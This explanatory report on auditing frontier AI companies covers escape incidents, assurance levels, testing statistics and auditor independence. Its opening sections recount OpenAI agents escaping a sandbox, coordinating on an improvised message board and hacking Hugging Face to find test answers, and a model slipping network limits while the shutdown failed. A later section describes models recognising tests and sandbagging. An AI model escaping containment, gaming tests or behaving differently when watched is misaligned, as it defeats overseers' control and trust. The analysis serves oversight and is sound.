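Tests for the released product can miss failures that occur during internal use. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model for long tasks that had failed in limited internal use in ways the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not caught. The company had paused access to the model and built new tests. Also on 20 July, OpenAI's security team traced a much more serious case to the company's own models.

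### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, without giving them direct internet access. The agents still got online, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents found a way out of the sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

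Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. The agents had obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI later added a note to its first statement, OpenAI (2026), saying that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model.

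Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the incident is portrayed. But Hugging Face had found the attack independently, the security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI's account also includes some unflattering details that a purely defensive one would have left vague.

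Even a careful audit of ChatGPT in June would probably have missed the danger, because the public product had protections that OpenAI had not applied to this internal test. A favourable report on the product could have been entirely correct. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

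Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI was already watching many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI is judging its own monitors in hindsight, and it improved them after studying this incident.

People had also seen warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand why the messages mattered, and the tests resumed after repairs. An assessor could look for this kind of failure by picking a few odd events from the logs and tracing who heard about each one.

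### August's repairs and September's pause

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the company's response. OpenAI had halted one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had strengthened the isolation of risky work and extended monitoring to all training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered. After a serious alert, staff were to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

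On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, although it should have seen only a stored copy of the web. The alarm went off within 15 minutes, and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until a person stopped it. An assessor who read these procedures at the end of August might well have approved them.

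The harm seems to have been slight, but the incident is instructive because OpenAI had written a safety case for the work. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although monitoring did detect the access, this did not stop the run promptly. A reviewer could have checked the document's logic, but finding these faults would have required attacking the network and setting off the alarm to see whether the run stopped.

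OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn reports that the research group Transluce had evidence of a possible further incident, an attempt by an OpenAI agent to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, which OpenAI had not confirmed. By then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before late July, many of which it had found only by going back through old records. A company's statement that it knows of no incidents is therefore weak evidence unless the company also explains how it looked for them.

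### Containment since October

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has set its strongest models to attack those layers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. An assessor could take this as good evidence that the testing is serious, but it is weaker evidence that the containment will hold, because the company cannot know what the next model will find.

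OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to stop runs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output is also meant to stop if the system itself fails. An assessor could time both kinds of stop, ideally without warning. She should note when the clock starts, because the 35 seconds exclude any time staff take to decide. In September, more than two hours passed between the acknowledged alarm and the stop.

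The company also wants documents like September's to become routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. In November, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This brings outsiders much closer to where things went wrong in July and September. The pilot's stated subjects do not include weight theft or supplier security.

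### Why one model is too small a unit

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. The Hugging Face incident, six months after they wrote this, fits their description closely. The model was unreleased, the flaws were in shared software from another company, and the warning got lost between teams. Auditors who examined these three areas separately could have judged each weakness tolerable and missed what the weaknesses made possible together.

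Developers' own rules can also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold of dangerous capability. It requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the next threshold, "Critical", regardless of release plans. Astra was the first model rated "Critical", in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The research model behind the July attack did not have that rating.

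The objection to auditing whole companies is that it would be slow, expensive and shallow. A team that must examine everything may spend its time collecting policies. Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to specialise if together they cover the company, but somebody then has to check for gaps between them. A reasonable minimum scope would follow the routes by which harm could spread. It would include every model that can run code or use tools, released or not, and every system such a model can reach, along with the people who receive its alarms. It would also include every place that holds a full copy of the weights, even if a cloud company owns the building. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments extend security duties beyond developers to companies that host models, companies that build products with them, and users.

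### Assets, claims and evidence

The claims below are invented examples, worded so that an assessor could test them.

| Asset | Claim | Evidence to collect | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Full copies exist only on six listed systems | Search of all storage; permission records; attempt to remove a dummy file | An earlier theft that left no trace; distillation |
| Training data and code | Nobody can change either without a second person's approval | Change history; sample of approvals; file fingerprints | Poison present when the data arrived; careless approvals |
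| Computing infrastructure | Training machines cannot reach the public internet | Network settings; repeated attacks by skilled testers and AI agents | Flaws that nobody has found; later changes |
| Staff access | People who leave lose all access within a day | Staff records compared with live accounts, including accounts used by software | Bribery, blackmail and stolen logins |
| Suppliers | No analytics supplier holds customers' names | Contracts; payments ledger; samples of outgoing data | Practices inside the supplier and at its own suppliers |
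| Deployed product | The email assistant cannot send anything without the user's approval | Permission settings; prompt-injection tests; logs | New tricks; users who approve without reading |
| Models used before release | Monitoring covers every run with tools, and staff can stop any run within five minutes of an alert | Chip-use records compared with monitoring logs; unannounced stop drills | Behaviour that monitors fail to recognise; slower reactions in a real emergency |

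## Access, evidence and levels of confidence

An assessor cannot honestly conclude more than her evidence supports. The developer decides how much evidence she sees, except where a law sets rules on access, as Illinois's does.

### What different kinds of access can show

Anyone can test the public product. If an assessor gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, she has shown that the product fails, and others can repeat the test. A refusal is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to answer, it may be able to answer but refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. Other customers may also have a slightly different product, because companies vary the filters, hidden instructions and even the model between groups of users.

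An unrestricted interface helps her tell these explanations apart. She still sends questions and reads answers, but she can switch off the filters and use a version of the model without its usual refusals. This lets her estimate what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards or stolen the weights. In June 2026 METR (2026) had such access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, and read the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before it was published.

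With access to a model's internals, an assessor can study the weights and the numbers the model computes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls full access white-box and partial access grey-box. It cites earlier research which found that testers who see only questions and answers may mistake what causes a model's behaviour. An assessor with the internals can look for signs that a model is holding back, or retrain a copy to see which abilities emerge. The internals don't help an assessor check the claim that only 40 named staff can read the weights, because the weight file doesn't record who has copied it.

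Training records let an auditor check how the company made the model and whether it made others. Samples of the training data may show that it included the test questions. Records of computing use let the auditor check roughly whether the company has declared all its work. Suppose the company's chips could have done 100 million hours of work in six months, while its declared training runs, experiments and customer traffic add up to 90 million. The chips could have been idle for the other 10 million hours, or the company could have used them for an undeclared model.

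An assessor can work out from security logs who opened the weights, when an alarm went off and how long staff took to respond. These logs and the permission records are together the best evidence for the 40-staff claim. But a clean log is good evidence only if she knows that nobody could have altered it.

Governance documents include minutes, release checklists and incident reports. An assessor can use them to check whether the company followed its own procedure, for example whether the executive who approved a release had the test results before signing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out who writes these documents and with what incentives, since a checklist filled in just before an audit looks much like one filled in on time.

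Interviews with staff can reveal what a company's documents leave out. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none, and needs access to people above all. An engineer can point out in five minutes that a backup system is missing from the official list. But engineers can also be mistaken, loyal to their employer or afraid for their jobs, so the assessor should use their answers mainly to decide which records to request next.

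### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four grades of audit. At higher levels, the auditor examines more of the company and relies less on the company's own statements. The costs in the table are rough estimates from the proposal. The last column, which is not part of the proposal, illustrates how each level would apply to the 40-staff claim.

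| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What she takes on trust | What she could say about the 40 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system through an interface, with filters on or off; an organisation chart and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | The company has a list of 40 people, and its written policy is consistent with the list |
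| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Key systems in part; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving her | The list matched the permissions on the systems she sampled |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; any system, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The list has matched the permissions on every copy found, month after month |
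| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the chips themselves and surprise inspections | That nobody has a wholly unknown way to cheat | The same, even if the company was trying to hide a copy |

An AAL-1 auditor runs her own tests for dangerous abilities, does some red teaming and asks key staff who reports to whom. She can catch abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. She will probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and she has little chance of noticing a system the company has not told her about. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other fields would not call this an audit. They take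 their label for it, "limited assurance", from those fields, but their four levels do not correspond exactly to the two levels of assurance accountants use.

At AAL-2 the auditor bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers are using. She reads unredacted safety cases, verifies most or all of their contents, and asks staff how they really make decisions. In the areas she examines, this should reveal carelessness, selectively reported results, and policies that people ignore. She could report that she had reproduced the company's capability tests and that it had followed its release procedure for one model. She could still miss a problem in a system outside her sample or a sustained effort to conceal something.

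AAL-3 is designed to catch most concealment. Everything the company does is open to examination by default, and the auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them. The lead auditor stays for years and brings in specialists. The auditors could state that they had continuous sight of all major training runs and that the computing records ruled out any undisclosed run above an agreed size. Someone who believed the company would cheat whenever it could would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring.

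AAL-4 is meant to convince sceptics. Several independently selected teams would check each other's work, inspect buildings at short notice and try to defeat their own verification tools. They would also offer bounties to employees who reported stolen or unaccounted-for computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such checks to verify an agreement on AI safety.

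They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 looks too weak to be of much use for security claims. An insurer worried about theft, for example, gains little from an auditor who has mostly read the company's own description of its defences.

### Why levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible

Auditors at AAL-3 would have to account for the company's computing well enough to rule out a major hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues describe this as technically hard. It requires records the company cannot forge. They propose cryptographic proof that a given run produced a given model, but this proof would have to work across all the chips a large developer uses.

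AAL-4 is stricter still. Chips would have to give trustworthy reports of what they were running, on software that engineers had mathematically proved correct, and inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Governments would probably have to take part, since private auditors lack the necessary legal authority and security clearances.

Auditors also need ways to examine secret material without being able to take it away. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that hides each side's material from the other. By January 2026 they had used it only on small AI systems not in commercial use.

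Brundage and colleagues guessed in January that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Current practice is well short of AAL-3, which includes continuous access to internal messages about safety and security. According to a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the outside assessors now starting work at OpenAI can read its Slack messages.

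### How much a clean test proves

More access does not remove the ordinary limits of testing. A model that refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test could still have a failure rate above zero and have passed by chance.

Call the true failure rate *p*. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians commonly look for the failure rate at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

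(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

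After 300 trials without a failure, 1% is an upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate could be zero, but 300 trials can't show that. If customers send the model a million requests like those tested each year, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 trials without a failure, and to lower it to one in a million, three million. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

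The same arithmetic applies to records. If an assessor randomly samples 300 of the year's 30,000 changes to the training code and finds that a second person approved every one, up to about 1% of all the changes, or 300, could still lack approval, including one made to sabotage the model.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the tester cares about. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not independent, and if the model has learned to refuse that question, they may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

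An attacker breaks the other assumption by choosing which requests to send. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request unless it contains a certain odd string of characters, which appears by chance in one in ten million requests. A tester who sends 300 random requests has about a 0.003% chance of finding it. She reports no failures and an upper bound of 1%, which is correct for random requests because their true failure rate is far lower. But an attacker who discovers the string puts it in every request and succeeds every time.

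An attacker without such a trick can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Testers have to imitate an attacker who learns. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test safeguards under strong adversarial pressure, and to keep some loosely structured red teaming because a fixed procedure will miss new kinds of weakness. A useful report would give the testers' skills, time, budget and access, and say whether they could change tactics after seeing how the defences responded. A finding that six experienced attackers with full knowledge of the network failed to copy a dummy file in eight weeks is good evidence, but no formula can convert it into a probability that the next team will fail.

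### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. It might be more careful than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, the tester measures behaviour that differs from what users will get, and more trials of the same kind won't correct the error.

Krywko describes an experiment that Transluce reported in August 2026. The researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models' responses differed little on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI company, they tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

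One response, which Chiodo favours, is to examine the model in ordinary use, where nothing indicates a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not let anyone anticipate problems. An assessor would do best to combine tests with samples of ordinary use, and to look at the model's internals for signs of deliberate underperformance, which Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-2. It also helps to examine earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives awareness of being tested as one reason why examining only the final version, shortly before release, is not enough.

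### How long a finding lasts

An assessor's finding applies to the system she examined, on the dates she examined it. Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become misleading within days or weeks. Even if the weights stay the same, the model may be able to do harm that it could not do during the audit if the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter.

One proposal is to check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture and general security change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor what changes quickly, such as system settings and the model's behaviour.

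For the 40-staff claim, the yearly review would examine how the company grants and removes access. A move to a new cloud provider would trigger a new search for copies of the weights. Between these reviews, a program could compare permissions with the list of 40 staff every hour and alert the auditor if anyone else was given access. None of these checks can replace the others, because the hourly check would not detect a copy on a server it had never been connected to, and the yearly review could miss an account that existed for only a week.

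An incident at Anthropic suggests why automated testing matters. In August 2026 the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier used as a filter. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, connects the gap with chemical and biological risks. If an auditor had approved the filter just before the gap opened, her report could have stayed in circulation for most of a year after it stopped being true. A daily automated test using requests the filter was supposed to block might have revealed the problem much sooner.

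Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. The finding would automatically lose its status if one of these conditions changed in a way that mattered. There is no agreement yet on which changes matter. If every small update suspended a certificate, a model that changes weekly would hardly ever have a valid one. But a rule that ignored small updates could miss a series of them that were dangerous together.

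### Access as a security risk

Developers have a serious objection to giving outsiders deep access. Those outsiders can leak what they see, and a spy may find it easier to steal from a small research group than from the developer. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work, saying that some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing and training. An auditor who works for several rivals might also carry ideas from one to another.

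The objection is strongest for the weights, which an auditor often doesn't need. To check the 40 names, she needs only permission records, logs and staff records. These are also sensitive, because a thief could use them to find out which 40 people to bribe, but the auditor can read them on the company's premises without taking a copy.

On-site review of this kind has begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. A team from Transluce was due to begin a six-week visit to OpenAI in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each team member and supplies the devices. The team may examine a handful of models, including at least one used only internally, along with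 selected tests of the models' alignment, records of earlier training runs and safety-case documents. The team can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

These precautions also restrict what the public will learn. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, although such models carried out most of July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI can also request that non-public information be redacted. Transluce can report which of its own requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted version. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive promised in September that it would be.

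Staff interviews have limits too. NPR reports that when employees who are not on a pre-approved list approach Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. It is hard to see how this rule protects secrets from thieves, since the employees already know them, and it makes it harder for a worried engineer to speak in confidence.

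Restricted teams are another answer. In company takeovers, a small "clean team" often reads the most sensitive documents and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, with different auditors seeing different parts of the company. A lead auditor still has to see enough to check for gaps between those parts.

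### The RUSI framework

The most detailed attempt to match access with precautions comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

Their main product is a grid whose rows list the kinds of access an evaluator might have, such as sending queries, reading the model's internals, changing them, or seeing training data. The columns list things that could go wrong, including theft of the model, sabotage, accidental leaks, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. Where a kind of access could contribute to a harm, the cell usually has a rating of low, medium or high.

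Permission to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone who has it could remove safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour. Sending queries ranks among the safest, but its theft risk is still rated medium because queries make distillation possible. Reading the internals is rated high risk for both theft and accidental exposure.

The developer can guard against theft by keeping the weights in a sealed computing environment that does not allow exports, and both sides can log the evaluator's sessions and screen the people involved. The framework recommends physical security keys and the fewest permissions that will do the job to protect against stolen passwords. It also recommends that evaluators' accounts expire automatically, which will be awkward for continuous monitoring because an AAL-3 auditor needs access for years. Yet the grid treats lingering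 access as a high risk wherever it reaches the computing infrastructure or lets someone alter the model. Shorter permissions with regular renewal would help, as would monitoring software that can send the auditor alerts but not the files.

The framework weakens the case for a blanket refusal, because a developer that cites security can now be asked which danger it means and why the matching precaution would not work. But the ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real examples did not involve evaluators. The framework also does not define how much access is enough. It concentrates on access to models and the systems around them, so it offers less guidance on the board minutes, staff records and interviews that a security audit would need.

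If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how much an outside assessor can establish with non-public material. It examines the argument, in a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

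Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR began the review on 6 March. Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, the survey questions, and details of how it had followed up with respondents. The two sides discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. METR also used confidential material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

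This access changed what METR could find. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a unanimous answer would have been consistent with any risk below 50%. The survey's title and wording may also have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. Five of the 16 respondents had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then stated in its public report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which readers of the public report could not have known.

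METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR instead relied largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. This result is more useful than a simple pass because it separates whether the claim is true from whether Anthropic had shown it to be true.

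METR disclosed the review's limits. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it lacked the expertise to investigate whether automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in those fields or in cybersecurity. It also did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep so much of the evidence out of the public report. The review covered what a model could do, so an insurer could not use it to find out who can copy the weights.

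Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but it did neither. Because it had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

METR published two versions of its review in May. One reflects corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, including a clearer account of the missing survey answer. The other, which METR (2026) recommends, assesses Anthropic's report as METR first received it. A reader who saw only the corrected version might not realise that the outside review had caught the error.

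The conclusion was also soon out of date. It did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that already existed when the review was published. METR had also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. By November, according to NPR, a new outside report about Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up model development had raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds its own successors.

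## Independence of auditors: who pays, who chooses and who inspects them

An auditor with access to every log and permission record can still write a lenient report if a strict one would make her firm lose the client. Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact when only the evidence influences her conclusion, and independent in appearance when a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would have no reason to doubt her.

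Suppose the auditor who confirms that only 40 staff can read a model's weights is married to the developer's head of security. She may have counted every account correctly, but the insurer reading her report cannot tell and will reasonably trust it less. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so independence rules mostly deal with things outsiders can see, such as shares, fees, jobs and relatives.

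### How assessors lose their independence

The fee is the obvious threat to an assessor's independence, and its share of the assessor's income matters more than the amount. A large accounting firm can survive losing one client, but many AI assessors are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, and can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they evaluate.

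The need for future access can influence even an assessor who charges nothing. Groups that test unreleased models rely on developers to give them access each time, and a developer may refuse a group that has embarrassed it. How much this matters depends on what else the group does. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but no threat to its existence. A group that only does pre-release testing would have to close if it lost access.

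Consulting gives the client something else to withdraw. It also means that the assessor may end up checking her own advice.

Staff move between developers and assessors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. On its checklist, evaluators state whether their staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. The truthful answer can be no for someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating a job there. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Academic journals also consider past interests. *PNAS*, for example, treats an interest as relevant if it existed within 48 months before a paper's submission.

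A rival of the audited company can also have a financial stake in the auditor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a competing drug company may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them.

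Finally, a client may control what the assessor publishes. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, and Transluce may not publish its results on OpenAI's internal models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. It also opposes developers owning evaluators or doing other significant business with them, and any payment that depends on the findings. It does not object to ordinary fees from the developer.

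All of this criticism concerns ties, and Bak-Coleman does not show that any evaluator softened a finding. The job talks are public because METR disclosed them, and METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's staff survey. But readers can't tell which findings such ties affected, if any. Ties among the assessors matter too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping boards and shared charitable funding among the Forum's twelve members. An insurer with favourable reports from two of them may therefore not have two fully independent opinions.

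### Why paying clients may get lenient auditors

The case against letting a company hire its own auditor rests on five premises:

1. The company chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year.
2. The company would rather have a favourable report.
3. The auditor wants to keep the contract.
4. Audits involve judgement, so an auditor can be lenient without lying. She can sample fewer servers, or decide that an extra account is not material.
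5. People who rely on the report cannot easily tell a lenient audit from a strict one.

If all five conditions hold, lenient auditors will tend to keep their clients and strict ones will tend to lose them, even if nobody takes a bribe. The market would gradually fill up with lenient auditors even if no auditor ever changed her habits. Psychologists have also suggested that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however hard they try.

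The usual objection is that auditors live by their reputation. A company pays for an audit because others will believe it, so an auditor known for leniency has nothing to sell. The disagreement comes down to four quantities. Let *V* be the value of the future business at stake, *q* the increase in the chance of losing it if the auditor is strict, *d* the chance that leniency comes to light, and *L* what exposure would cost her firm. Leniency pays when

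*qV* > *dL*

Suppose a developer buys a $1 million audit every year, and the auditor hopes to sell it five more. A strict report would raise the chance of losing all five by 50 percentage points, so being strict would cost the auditor an expected $2.5 million. If being exposed for leniency would cost it $20 million, the auditor gains from being lenient unless the chance of exposure is above 12.5%. This invented example shows why an auditor can value its reputation highly and still gain from leniency if exposure is unlikely.

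Lenient security audits are especially unlikely to be exposed. An auditor may overlook 60 people with access to the model's weights, and a thief may never approach any of them. If someone does steal the model, the theft may leave no trace. Reputation also keeps auditors strict only if the client is paying for credibility. A developer that only needs a document to satisfy a law might look for an auditor known to be lenient.

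### The experiment in Gujarat

The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the argument on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with its pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

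The system already had safeguards that would look credible in an AI law. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. In practice there was little oversight. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than it would usually have cost to take and analyse the required samples, and some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

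The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put half of the plants in each region under new rules, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
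- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the agency also repeated readings at a random sample of these plants so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the repeated readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than much lower readings. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply drawn more honest auditors.

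Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audit, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports would probably have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

This is strong evidence against relying on reputation alone, since auditors in Gujarat had reputations and licences to lose and many still reported false readings. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate the effect of random assignment from that of pooled fees or repeat measurements. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

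Some AI claims, like pollution readings, can be checked by repeating the measurement. For example, a second team could export the list of people with access to the model weights a week later and see whether the names match. Red-teaming results are harder to check this way. If the second team breaks in where the first failed, the first may have been lazy, or the second may have been lucky or more skilled. Paying auditors for agreement with a second team could also discourage them from reporting an unusual weakness that the other team might miss.

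### Arthur Andersen and the inspection of auditors

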